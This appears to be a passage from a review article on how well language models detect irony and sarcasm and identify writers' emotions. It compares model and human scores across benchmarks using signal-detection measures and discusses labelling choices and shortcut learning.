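*CogToM*, a more recent benchmark by Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026), gives a similar impression. It tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, on 46 theory-of-mind tasks. Most accuracy scores on non-literal language were between 80% and 95%. But GPT-5.1 helped write the questions, and the researchers revised or discarded those on which it disagreed with human annotators. This procedure removes mistakes, but also many borderline cases.

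These differences explain most of the conflict. When a story is either plainly sarcastic or plainly literal, a model can get the right answer just by noticing a clash between the words and the facts. Even a model that calls remarks ironic on very little evidence can do well, because a literal remark about a real success provides almost none. Stories with lies, exaggerations or uninformed listeners fall between the two, and such a model will wrongly call many of their remarks ironic. Guo and colleagues found that people also did fairly badly on stories like these, calling 38% of the non-ironic remarks ironic.

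Models can still miss irony that is obvious to a native speaker. In one story from *VakyArth* (2026), a benchmark for Indian languages, somebody arrives late and their aunt says in Punjabi, "The VIP has arrived, now we can start the program." All five models tested, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, took this for a warm welcome. This is only one example. To catch the irony, a reader needs to know how this aunt, or aunts in general, would use "VIP", which the story does not explain.

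A reader can recognise sarcasm and still not know what the speaker feels. In *CEI*, Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to name the speaker's main emotion in 300 short scenarios of sarcasm, passive aggression and other indirect speech. In one, a programmer wipes out most of a team's work for the day and a teammate sighs, "Well, that went... great." All three annotators chose sadness, though others might have expected anger. Annotators agreed unanimously in only 14% of scenarios, so even a full description of the situation often allows several readings.

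### Do different errors show a lack of understanding?

Guo and colleagues conclude that current models produce the right outputs "without exhibiting the underlying cognitive mechanisms". In their view, the models detect a clash between the remark and the context but lack the second-order theory of mind needed to tell irony from a lie.

Their own results count against the second half of that claim. Amy's words clash with the facts whether she is joking with Cathy or lying to the director, so a model that noticed only the clash would answer the question about her intentions the same way both times. The models instead answered it very differently in the two cases. They also beat people on the question of what the speaker expects the listener to believe, which Guo and colleagues included to test second-order theory of mind. Siy, Keeling and colleagues (*LLMs achieve adult human performance on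 higher-order theory of mind tasks*, 2025) likewise found that GPT-4 and Flan-PaLM, a Google model, could match or nearly match adults on questions about what one person thinks another person thinks.

Models may pass such tests by matching familiar patterns. In a classic false-belief story, somebody looks for an object where they left it, unaware that another person has moved it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes how models that solve this story may fail after small changes, such as making the container transparent. It notes that some of these failures may come from poor knowledge of the physical world, since the models have never seen a transparent bag, and not from an inability to track beliefs.

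Strachan and colleagues also gave the altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. Odd errors after a small change therefore don't prove that a model has no theory of mind, since many people make such errors too.

Another part of their study shows that GPT-4 can make a correct inference but be too cautious to commit to it. In one story, Jill has just bought new curtains, and Lisa tells her they are horrible. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually replied that it couldn't tell from the story, which counted as wrong. When the researchers instead asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly for every story.

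The same study also has an example of the opposite, where a high score was misleading. Llama 2 70B got nearly perfect scores on the original stories, where the correct answer was always that the speaker did not know. In new stories, it was no more likely to say that the speaker knew when the text implied this than when the text gave no clue. Its high score had come largely from a tendency to answer that the speaker did not know. Neither a good score nor a bad one is therefore strong evidence about understanding until someone changes the facts in the stories and checks whether the answers change too.

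By that standard, the models in the Chinese experiment handle beliefs and intentions well but misuse the word "irony", or at least use it more loosely than the researchers do. This is a failing, because a user who asks whether a colleague was being ironic will get the wrong answer if the colleague was lying. But it is narrower than a failure to understand people, and may be easier to fix.

### Can the threshold be corrected?

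If the models' only problem is a low threshold, raising it should help a great deal. With a neutral threshold (c = 0), the formulas give Gemini 2.5 Pro a hit rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 15%, for an accuracy of 85%. This estimate is optimistic because it relies on the fragile d′ of 2.07. People with a neutral threshold would score 76%.

Research on other decisions suggests that thresholds are easier to change than sensitivity. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models different system prompts and measured how well they refused dangerous requests while accepting harmless ones. All 13 were readier to refuse when the prompt emphasised refusing than when it emphasised answering. The average threshold (c) was 0.30 with the first kind of prompt and 0.55 with the second. Sensitivity changed less consistently.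 The researchers tested two of the models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on only about 30 requests.

That is a shift of 0.25. Gemini 2.5 Pro would need a shift nearly six times as large to move from −1.46 to 0, so a general instruction to be careful about irony would probably not be enough.

Developers can also change a model's decision threshold, c, by intervening inside the model. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models take actions, such as using a software tool, at the right times. They added a fixed pattern to a model's internal numbers while it ran, which moved one Mistral model's c from 0.39 to −0.13 on a test of tool use. They could also train such a shift into a model permanently without significantly changing its sensitivity. None of these studies tested irony, and the best threshold would depend on the use, since mistaking a sincere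 message for a joke matters much more when the writer is in distress.

A new threshold would not help if the model rates lies as highly as irony. The estimated average ratings above are about 0.94 for ironic remarks and 0.87 for the most explicit lies. A threshold of 0.9 would separate the two if individual ratings stayed close to those averages, but not if they varied widely. Guo and colleagues could check this by trying every threshold on their existing ratings and counting the hits and false alarms at each.

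If no cut-off works, the model would have to make better use of what it already represents. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found a comparable gap with true and false statements containing negations. Simple programs could tell almost perfectly from the models' internal numbers which statements were true, but several models did not use this information in their answers. The later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant fixed the answers.

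Such training can also make a model worse on other kinds of text. In another experiment, Laubrock trained a model on 2,000 news texts labelled as written by a person or by AI. Its judgements improved on newspaper and textbook passages, but on chat messages it began to mistake human writing for AI writing and vice versa. A model trained to separate irony from lies in tidy stories could similarly misjudge the posts people actually write.

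An easier experiment would be to repeat the 140 stories with a definition in the prompt: a remark is ironic only if the speaker expects the listener to realise that it is not meant literally. The models already answer questions about that expectation better than people do. If the definition removed most of the false alarms, the problem would be largely one of vocabulary. If the models still rated Amy's lie to the director at 0.87, Guo and colleagues would have much stronger evidence that the models cannot combine their separate inferences about a story into a correct judgement of irony.

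## Sarcasm in real posts

The reader of a test story knows how badly Amy sang and whom she wanted to impress. However, a stranger who sees the post "Really happy that the weather has stayed like this for the whole weekend" does not know where the writer lives or whether it rained there. The writer was being sarcastic, but most of the five people who read the post for *Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!* (Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) thought it was sincere.

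According to *The Register Gap* (2026), Nigerian writers often signal sarcasm by switching from Standard English into Pidgin, a cue missing from benchmarks built from other countries' posts.

Only the writer of a post knows what it meant, but even the writer's own label can look wrong. One person complained of losing a follower after saying they were unwell, and added "Dontcha love Twitter". The writer labelled this as sincere, but the human readers and the best program called it sarcastic. Abu Farha and colleagues suspect that the label is wrong.

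### Which sarcasm each label finds

Researchers collect different posts, and label the same post differently, depending on whether they rely on hashtags, readers or authors to identify sarcasm. Collecting posts by tags such as #sarcasm, or "/s" on Reddit, favours writers who fear that readers will miss the joke. Tagged posts are also not always sarcastic. Oprea and Magdy (2020), in *iSarcasm*, give the example "#sarcasm annoys me!", whose writer is talking about sarcasm rather than using it.

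Many researchers remove the hashtags and have people check the posts. Oprea and Magdy examined 831 tweets checked this way and found that readers had judged 486 (58%) not sarcastic. If a researcher keeps only the other 345, the collection will contain only sarcasm that strangers can spot, and both people and models will score higher on it than on sarcasm in general.

A third method is to find comments whose writers later explained "I was being sarcastic" and label those comments as sarcastic. The labels are reliable, but the sample over-represents comments that somebody had misunderstood.

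### Asking the authors

To avoid relying on hashtags or readers to label sarcasm, Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three sincere tweets from their own accounts. The tweets had to be at least two days old so that nobody could write one for the survey. Participants also had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrite it sincerely.

One participant had tweeted thanks to an author for being "so entertaining" at a book signing in Edinburgh, and mentioned catching a flight. The participant explained that the author had berated them and accused them of lying about a flight to Singapore. A reader who had not been at the signing could hardly guess that from the tweet.

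A linguist checked the explanations and dropped tweets whose writers had not given a clear one. This and other checks removed more than a third of the sarcastic tweets but only one sincere tweet, leaving 777 sarcastic and 3,707 sincere. The collection therefore favours sarcasm that its writer could explain. The linguist classed 324 of the 777 as sarcasm in the narrow sense, criticism of somebody the tweet addresses, and 245 as irony without obvious criticism. The rest were satire, exaggeration, understatement or rhetorical questions. None of the tweets had a sarcasm hashtag, so a researcher who treated untagged tweets as sincere would have mislabelled all 777.

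Three people then judged each tweet in a test set, and Oprea and Magdy compared the majority's verdict with the author's.

| | Readers: sarcastic | Readers: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author: sarcastic | 61 | 26 |
| Author: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 |

Readers found 70% of the sarcasm in the author-labeled tweets, compared with 42% in the hashtag collection. But 45% of the author-labeled tweets they called sarcastic were sincere. In the hashtag collection, only 7% of the tweets they called sarcastic had no tag. Measured by hashtags, readers seem mainly to miss sarcasm, but author labels show that they also often see it where the writer intended none.

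The readers' F1 score was 0.616. The best of seven neural networks scored 0.364, although it had scored 0.874 on a collection of hashtagged tweets. Part of the drop may come from the rarity of sarcasm in the new test, which tends to lower F1. Even so, 0.364 is very poor, since a program that called all 459 tweets sarcastic would have scored 0.319. The network's precision and recall imply that it also called most of the tweets sarcastic, about 292 of them, including 69 of the 87 that were.

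### People and machines in English and Arabic

Abu Farha and colleagues repeated the comparison with stronger programs and a second language. They used 1,400 English and 1,400 Arabic texts labelled by the people who wrote them, including 200 sarcastic texts in each language. Five native speakers judged every text after passing a short test on clear-cut examples. The researchers compared them with the winning systems from a 2022 competition, which combined several small language models fine-tuned for the task.

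The table gives the number of posts behind each score, and adds the sensitivity (d′) that these numbers imply.

| | English: five readers | English: best system | Arabic: five readers | Arabic: best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic posts found (of 200) | 161 | 128 | 150 | 176 |
| Sincere posts called sarcastic (of 1,200) | 164 | 95 | 101 | 249 |
| F1 score | 0.613 | 0.605 | 0.665 | 0.563 |
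| d′ | 1.95 | 1.77 | 2.05 | 1.99 |

Abu Farha and colleagues write that people outperformed the English system on both sarcastic and sincere posts, but in their own figures the readers made 164 mistakes on sincere posts and the system made 95. The readers' overall accuracy was 85.5%, slightly below the 85.7% they would have got by calling every post sincere.

In Arabic, it was the system that labeled posts sarcastic too readily. The d′ values suggest that people and machines distinguished sarcastic posts from others about equally well in both languages. They differed more in their threshold for calling a post sarcastic, as people and models did with the opera stories.

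They also made different mistakes. People recognized the sarcasm in "Politicians are so honest it melts my heart", but the English system missed it, perhaps because of the idiom. The system recognized it in "Wow, work is just so rewarding and fulfilling right now", which people took as sincere. Abu Farha and colleagues suggest that the system had learned to associate gushing posts with sarcasm. That association would also explain why it mistook "Well this is awesome news to wake up to!" for sarcasm, as people did. Both missed the sarcasm in a post that praised Joe Biden as a great president like no other, which a reader can't detect without knowing the writer's politics.

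The Arabic system recognised the sarcasm in all 45 posts that used proverbs, while people missed ten of them. It missed only one of 21 sarcastic posts with dialect words, while people missed eight. Its underlying model was trained on a billion tweets, so it may have had more exposure to some dialects than the readers had. Out of 45 posts with complex metaphors, people missed 11 and the system missed eight. One that only the system missed was a joke that Jordanians lose 79% of their good deeds while driving. Neither people nor the system recognised the sarcasm in "I am looking for a serious relationship".

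Missing information caused most of the human errors in English. Of the 39 sarcastic posts that readers missed, 14 required knowledge of the writer and 13 required knowledge of the world. When readers saw a sarcastic post next to its author's sincere rewrite and had to say which was sarcastic, the majority answer was right 97% of the time, compared with 87% for the system. Seeing both versions makes the task much easier, but people reading posts in a feed don't have the rewrite.

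### General models from 2024 to 2026

The systems in that competition could do only the task they were trained for. In *SarcasmBench*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested whether general models such as GPT-4 could do as well from a prompt. They compared 11 general models with smaller fine-tuned ones on six collections of tweets and forum posts, and concluded that the smaller models were still ahead. These results are now out of date, but people still cite them.

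One of the collections appears, from the counts, to be the same 1,400 English posts that Abu Farha's readers judged. Zhang and colleagues used 299 of them for testing and reported an F1 score of 63.5% for RoBERTa, a small fine-tuned model. GPT-4 Turbo scored 39.8% without examples and 52.3% with two.

That comparison is unreliable because the two models' scores seem to be calculated differently. GPT-4 Turbo's scores fit a test set with 38 sarcastic posts and measure how well it found them. RoBERTa's accuracy, precision and recall cannot all be right for the same 299 posts if they were calculated the same way. They look more like averages over the sarcastic and the sincere posts, which are usually higher because sincere posts are easier to classify. GPT-4 Turbo would score about 69% if its results were averaged that way, which is higher than RoBERTa's score.

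Accuracy does not depend on this choice. By that measure, RoBERTa led 80.7% to 74.5% on one collection of forum debates, and GPT-4 Turbo led 73.3% to 70.1% on another. So the fine-tuned models were competitive, but the evidence that they were generally better is weaker than the headline suggests.

The published scores also imply how often the general models saw sarcasm in sincere posts:

| | Sarcastic posts found (of 38) | Sincere posts called sarcastic (of 261) |
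|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, two examples | 34 | 58 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, two examples | 37 | 189 |
| Llama 3 8B, no examples | 38 | 259 |

Llama 3 8B labeled all but two of the posts sarcastic. GPT-4 Turbo's figures give a d′ of about 2.0, close to that of Abu Farha's five readers, but there were so few sarcastic posts that a couple of different answers would change it noticeably. GPT-4 Turbo's F1 score was lower than the readers' mainly because it labeled 22% of the sincere posts sarcastic, compared with their 14%.

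Reddit replies were also difficult for models available in early 2025. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) includes 200 questions, each with three replies and the posts they answer. A model gets a point only if it classifies all three replies correctly, so guessing would earn 12.5%. If a model has the same chance *p* of getting each reply right, and its mistakes are independent, its expected score is *p*³, so the cube root of its score roughly estimates its accuracy on single replies.

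| | All three right | Estimated accuracy per reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37.5% | 72% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.5% | 66% |
| o3-mini (high) | 24.0% | 62% |

DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering, did worse than the other two. The larger o3 had answered 93% of the sarcasm questions about short stories correctly, so reasoning models can evidently recognise sarcasm when given the background. But the Reddit labels come from writers' use of "/s", so some of the replies labelled sincere may be untagged sarcasm. Kazemi and colleagues report no human score for these questions, so it is unclear how much better anyone could do.

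Recognising the type of sarcasm is harder still. Gao, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Sarc7*, sorted sarcastic lines into seven types: self-deprecating, brooding, deadpan, polite, obnoxious, raging and manic. "Sure, I'd love to stay late again — who needs weekends?" is brooding, for example, because politeness masks the frustration. Sarc7 often appears alongside tests of online posts, but it consists of television dialogue from a 2019 dataset. Popular Science's *Neural network trained on ‘Friends’ can recognize sarcasm* describes how that dataset was built from shows such as *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*.

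Gemini 2.5 had the highest average F1 score of the five models, 0.37 across the categories. A person who relabelled the lines scored 0.67 against the majority view of four others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy, 57.1%, but always answering "not sarcasm" would have been about 50% accurate. With the same prompt, Claude identified 91% of the lines without sarcasm, 33% of the deadpan ones and only 6% of the brooding ones.

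A model can detect sarcasm but still score low on identifying its type, for example by labeling a brooding remark deadpan. The models also received only the words, whereas sitcom writers expect the actor's voice to convey some of the sarcasm.

Even with sound and video, another general model was worse at detecting sarcasm than a much simpler program trained for the task. *SarcasmReasoner* (2026) reports that on television dialogue, Qwen3-Omni-30B Thinking had an average F1 score of 63%, while the simpler program reached 70%.

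*Focus on What You Need* (2026) reports results on items that pair text with pictures. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B saw only the text and classified about 60% of the items correctly. GPT-4V also saw the pictures and classified 71% correctly. It found 97% of the sarcastic items but, judging from its scores, also called about 47% of the sincere ones sarcastic.

Although these two papers appeared in 2026, most of the models in them are small or several years old, and the newest, Qwen3-Omni, is from 2025. A flagship model of late 2026 could do considerably better, so the scores are poor evidence of what current models can do. The tendency to see too much sarcasm is more interesting because it appears in models from different companies, on both stories and posts.

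### Sarcasm written by machines

Collecting labels from authors is slow, and few such datasets exist. *A Multi-Aspect Evaluation Framework for Synthetic Data* (Majer, Barić and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as a cheap way to generate more examples. A researcher can ask a model for a thousand sarcastic remarks and know what label each one should have.

Tests built from machine-written sarcasm can be badly misleading. In *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?*, Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh (2026) found that models with near-perfect accuracy on machine-written sarcasm did no better than random guessing on human language. They attribute the gap to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that happens to go with the right answer instead of on the meaning.

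The shortcut they identify involves entropy, a measure of how hard the next word is to predict. If the possible next words have probabilities *p*, then

entropy = −Σ *p* × log *p*

If two words are equally likely, the entropy is about 0.69. If one word has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is only 0.33. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their text usually has lower entropy than text by people.

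Suppose a model wrote all the sarcastic remarks in a test and people wrote all the sincere ones. A program that recognised machine writing could score 100% without being able to detect sarcasm. It couldn't tell sarcastic from sincere remarks in human posts, because both have the irregularities of human writing.

Mahato and colleagues support their explanation with three methods. They compared the entropy of the texts and studied how the models arranged them in their internal representations. These two methods can show that models separate texts by a statistical trace, but not that the trace determines their answers. To test that, the researchers used causal intervention, which means changing something and checking whether the answers change too. They conclude that the models were exploiting the traces of generated text and were "semantically blind" to the cues that signal irony.

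At least some language models detect sarcasm better than chance. In SarcasmBench's author-labelled test, GPT-4 Turbo called 89% of the sarcastic posts sarcastic, but only 22% of the sincere ones. GPT-4o got three Reddit replies right about three times as often as chance would predict.

The finding is mainly a problem for tests that use generated sarcasm, because a near-perfect score on them is no evidence that a model can read sarcasm written by people. A developer who relied on such a score could release a model that fails with its first users. This objection does not apply to o3's 93% on short stories, because researchers wrote the stories themselves.

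### What "human level" can mean

Whether a model reads sarcasm at human level depends on which humans it is compared with. On Abu Farha's English posts, individual readers had an F1 score of 0.523, while five readers voting together reached 0.613. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.523 on a sample of apparently the same posts, which matches a typical stranger but not a group of five. The writers' friends, whom nobody tested, would probably score higher than both the typical stranger and the group.

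Who labels the posts matters just as much. In English, an average of 86% of the readers' votes went to the winning answer, but half of the posts that the majority called sarcastic were sincere according to their authors. A model that copied the majority perfectly would score 1 on a test with reader labels and 0.613 on a test with author labels.

Models may also differ in whether they agree more with speakers or with observers about what is sarcastic. In *The Difficult Case of Intended and Perceived Sarcasm*, Jang and Frassinelli (2025) tested models on replies to described situations. The speakers and four to six observers had rated the replies for sarcasm. BERT, a small model that the researchers fine-tuned, agreed better with observers (an F1 score of 0.77) than with speakers (0.72). Llama 3.1 8B, which they did not fine-tune, agreed better with speakers (0.70) than with observers (0.64).

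Those scores are for replies in which the speaker's sarcasm matched their annoyance. When speakers were sarcastic without being annoyed, or annoyed without being sarcastic, observers agreed with them less and the models did worse. One speaker, asked about plans for a date, answered, "We're going for Malaysian and then a gig." The speaker rated this as completely sarcastic and reported almost no annoyance, but an observer who had the context saw no sarcasm in it.

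The amount of sarcasm in a test affects how useful its scores are in practice. One in seven of Abu Farha's English posts was sarcastic, because of how the researchers collected them. If only one in twenty posts in a feed were sarcastic, and the five readers kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, only about 24% of the posts they called sarcastic would actually be sarcastic. A model with the same rates would also be wrong about most of the posts it labeled sarcastic in that feed.

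Some intentions cannot be recovered from the text. If a delighted skier and a soaked camper could both write the same words about the weekend's weather, even a skilled reader cannot tell from those words which of them wrote the post. Readers can at best estimate the probability of sarcasm, and a model could be better at this than people without being certain about any single post. To test a model's estimates, researchers could take all the posts to which it gives a 70% chance of sarcasm and check whether about 70% of their authors say they were being sarcastic.

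## Recovering the emotion a writer felt or expressed

A reader who recognizes that "Great, another meeting" is sarcastic knows that the writer isn't pleased, but not whether they are annoyed, exhausted, worried about a deadline or even close to tears. Strangers are not very good at naming a writer's emotion, and models from 2024 and 2025 do it about as well as they do, sometimes better.

### Felt, expressed and perceived

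The emotion a writer feels, the one they express and the one a reader perceives can all differ. A colleague might feel panic about a deadline but write a message that expresses mild irritation, and a reader might take it for amusement. A dataset's labels can record any of the three.

Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, collected 7,200 social media posts from 1,101 native English speakers in the UK and Ireland. Each post combined text with an image and was about an event that had made its writer feel angry, disgusted, afraid, joyful, sad or surprised. The writers labelled both the emotion they had felt during the event and the one they had expressed in the post.

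The main emotion writers felt differed from the one they expressed in about 10% of posts, from 2% of posts expressing joy to 15% of those expressing disgust. Writers tended to leave out negative emotions they had felt, but rarely expressed emotions they had not felt. The true rate of concealment may be higher, because someone who hid a feeling completely may have had no post about it to submit.

Most datasets don't label the emotion the writer felt, since only the writer can supply that label. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026) describes an exception, a competition that used essays American service workers wrote over several years. With each essay, the workers rated their own mood for valence and arousal (how intense or energetic the feeling was).

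### Models against the people who wrote the posts

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 recent posts from 123 social media users in the United States. For each post, the writer ticked every emotion it expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six strangers then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's gender, race and age group, and three differed from the writer in at least two of these.

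Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same instructions as the strangers. All five models are now more than two years old. The researchers took a majority vote within each group and compared it with the author's labels. The table shows averages across the emotions, so grief counts as much as joy even if it is much rarer.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
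|---|---|---|---|
| Five models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Readers from the author's demographic group | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Other readers | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models outperformed readers from the author's group because they had higher recall. They found half of the emotions that authors had ticked, compared with 29% for those readers, but were no more precise.

The voting probably exaggerates the models' lead. If one reader ticks joy, another excitement and a third love, no emotion gets two votes and the group's answer is empty. For readers from other groups, the median F1 score on a post was zero, so on at least half of the posts their combined answer included none of the author's emotions. The models agreed with each other more consistently, which makes a label more likely to get enough votes.

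Individual readers from the author's group had an average recall of 0.39, and other readers had 0.35. These figures are averaged across posts rather than emotions, so they are only roughly comparable with the table, but they suggest that people notice more than their votes show.

Individual readers did only slightly better when they belonged to the writer's demographic group, with an average F1 score of 0.30 instead of 0.28. Telling the models the writer's age, gender and race produced a statistically significant improvement, but the models' median F1 score on a post stayed at about 0.40.

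Both people and models saw the images included in 56% of the posts, so these scores do not measure the reading of plain text. Although the models did better on average, readers from the author's group matched or outperformed them on grief, sadness and curiosity.

People and models did best when the author had almost named the emotion, for example with "happy" or "thank you". One post they got wrong read, "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove." Its author had ticked love, excitement and optimism. The emoticon shows the author is pleased, but nothing in the text points to optimism. Recipients in Holtgraves's study had the same trouble with text messages.

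Other authors ticked "neutral" for posts that contained emotional language. Li and colleagues suspect that some of the authors' labels were careless but kept them because nobody else can check what an author felt.

### Why agreement among readers proves little

Bagdon and colleagues had three readers label each of 1,440 posts from their collection. They also tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a small 2025 language model that accepts images, without giving it any examples. They trained CLIP, an older model for matching images with text, on the other 5,760 posts.

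| Comparison | F1 score |
|---|---|
| One reader with the author | 0.47 |
| Majority of three readers with the author | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with the author | 0.49 |
| CLIP with the author | 0.51 |
| One reader with another reader | 0.57 |

CLIP's lead over individual readers was statistically significant, but its lead over the majority vote was not. The models relied mainly on the text. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.47 without the images, and CLIP did almost as well with random images as with the right ones.

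The last row shows that readers agreed with each other more than with the author. If we treat the scores roughly as percentages of posts, two readers who are each right about 47% of posts can both be right about at most 47%. If they agree on 57%, they must choose the same wrong emotion for at least 10%.

Readers can agree on the wrong emotion because they all see the same incomplete evidence. If a colleague types "Great, another meeting" because they are relieved that a cancelled meeting is back on, three strangers may all call it annoyance. Adding more strangers would make the result look more reliable without making it more accurate. Majority voting corrects mistakes that readers make independently, and it raised the score here by only 0.01.

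Readers also described the event behind each post in their own words. Their descriptions resembled each other's more than the writer's, so they often shared a mistaken idea of what had happened. Bagdon and colleagues sorted the descriptions into four equal groups by similarity to the writer's. Readers' F1 scores rose from 0.34 in the least similar group to 0.61 in the most similar. For sadness, they rose from 0.41 to 0.79.

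Readers had even more trouble when authors had expressed a different emotion from the one they felt. On those posts, the F1 score for the expressed emotion was on average 0.25 lower for readers and 0.21 lower for CLIP, which suggests that authors who disguise a feeling often don't clearly convey the emotion they express instead.

Scores against reader labels therefore need careful interpretation, even for newer models. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) compares Gemini 3.5 Flash with six people who rated the emotions in 450 remarks from therapy. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.66 for depression to 0.80 for disgust. This is good evidence that Gemini can do much of a human rater's work, but not that Gemini or the human raters identified what the speakers felt.

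### Guessing the word the writer used

Another way to get labels from writers is to find posts in which they name their own feelings. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built the EXPRESS benchmark from about 33,700 Reddit posts containing phrases such as "I feel scared". They hid the emotion word and asked 14 models to fill it in. The hidden words covered 251 emotions. The posts averaged 259 words, so the models had much more context than a text message provides.

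In one post, someone who has been given a film role worries that the director will find out they can't act. The hidden word was "afraid", though "excited" or "proud" would have been reasonable guesses from the opening alone.

Shu and colleagues counted exact matches, but also gave a more lenient score based on a published word list, which links each emotion word to any of eight basic emotions and to positive or negative sentiment. "Angry" and "furious" have the same links, so either counts as correct for the other.

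| | Exact word | Same basic emotions and sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 31.3% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o, four similar examples | 36.4% | 43.6% |
| RoBERTa Base | 31.8% | 36.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no examples | 26.4% | 33.8% |

These results are out of date, since the newest models tested are from 2024. RoBERTa, a far smaller model from 2019, matched GPT-4o at recovering exact words, probably because it was originally trained to fill in hidden words. The benchmark therefore measures both how well a model predicts wording and how well it reads emotion. A model that understood the post perfectly could still write "grateful" where the author wrote "thankful".

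Reasoning step by step did not improve GPT-4o's results, and it made most of the other models' results worse. More context did not help either. On a sample of 1,000 posts, GPT-4o found the exact word 34.8% of the time in extracts averaging 353 words and 34.6% of the time in the full posts, which averaged 1,353 words.

GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B overused "anxious", "overwhelmed" and "frustrated", while people more often wrote plain words such as "scared", "sad" and "tired". The models also tended to weaken the emotion, writing "angry" for "furious" or "afraid" for "terrified". At least the first of these mistakes doesn't show up in the more forgiving score, though the difference could matter a great deal to someone deciding how urgently to reply.

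Shu and colleagues then showed three emotion researchers 213 posts for which GPT-4o and the writer had chosen clearly different words, without revealing who had chosen which word. By majority vote, the researchers preferred GPT-4o's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89. They found both equally suitable for five and had no majority for the other 22.

The difference between 97 and 89 could easily be chance, and the three researchers agreed unanimously on only 36% of the posts. Experts are also readers, so their preference for GPT-4o's word over the writer's shows that its guesses were plausible, not that the writers had misdescribed themselves. There is no score for people on the main task. Holtgraves's recipients also had to supply the word, but they are a poor substitute because they read much shorter messages about fewer emotions.

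### Tests of emotional intelligence

Models look much better on psychologists' tests of emotional intelligence. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five such tests to six models in December 2024 and January 2025: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Copilot 365 and two versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4 and o1). The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original studies.

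| Test | What the test-taker does | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | Mostly names the emotion a situation would cause | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Names two emotions in a longer story | 85% | 67% |
| STEM | Picks the best action for somebody who is upset | 78% | 52% |
| GECo Regulation | Picks helpful thoughts after a setback at work | 86% | 56% |
| GECo Management | Decides how to treat an upset colleague or client | 75% | 45% |

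Only the first two tests are about identifying emotions, and the models led by 18 percentage points on those, compared with 26 to 30 on the others. The lead also depends on which people the models are compared with. Schlegel and colleagues gave the tests, with shortened versions of the STEM and STEU, to 467 other people, who averaged 62%.

In one STEU question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace. The test-taker must choose what Alfonso is most likely to feel, and the correct answer is relief. The test's designers derived the answers from a theory of which situations cause which emotions, not from real people's reports of what they felt. For the STEM, experts decided which actions were best. High scores therefore show that a model's answers match what psychologists expect people to feel and do.

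The questions also include facts that a short message leaves out. In one GEMOK question, Rachel is at a concert by her favourite band, and the story describes her laughter, her faster heartbeat and her wish that the moment could last forever. Someone in her place might text only "at the concert".

The difference can be written as a formula:

P(emotion | message) = Σ P(emotion | situation, message) × P(situation | message)

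The sum runs over all the situations the writer might be in. The tests describe the situation, so they mainly measure the first factor. A person reading a short message also has to estimate the second factor.

Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that "Great, another meeting" refers to the fourth meeting since Monday, and a 20% chance that it refers to a welcome one. If the probability that the writer is annoyed is 90% in the first case and 5% in the second, the overall probability of annoyance is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 73%. Another reader, who has heard that the team got its budget at the last meeting, might reverse the 80% and the 20%. Their estimate would be 22%, even though both readers agree on how likely the writer is to be annoyed in each case.

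Bagdon and colleagues' results show that knowing the situation behind a post helps a model identify the writer's emotion. When they trained and tested CLIP on the writers' descriptions of events instead of the text of the posts, its F1 score rose from 0.51 to 0.60. They had removed the names of the target emotions from the descriptions, so those words could not give away the answer. The remaining errors may partly reflect CLIP's limitations, but people also react differently to the same event, and a test based on what people typically feel leaves out that variation.

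### How models organise emotions

In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how models relate emotions to each other. They gave Llama 3.1 models 5,000 short situations written by GPT-4o, added "The emotion in this sentence is" after each one, and recorded the probability that each model gave to each of 135 emotion words.

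They then measured how often two words were likely in the same situations. If *Y*(*n*, *a*) is the probability of word *a* in situation *n*, the overlap between words *a* and *b* is

*C*(*a*, *b*) = Σ *Y*(*n*, *a*) × *Y*(*n*, *b*)

summed over all situations. Suppose 40% of the total overlap for "optimism" is with "joy", but only 10% of the total for "joy" is with "optimism". The model usually finds joy likely when it finds optimism likely, but not the other way round, so the method places optimism under joy as a more specific emotion. It adds such a link only if the larger share exceeds a chosen threshold.

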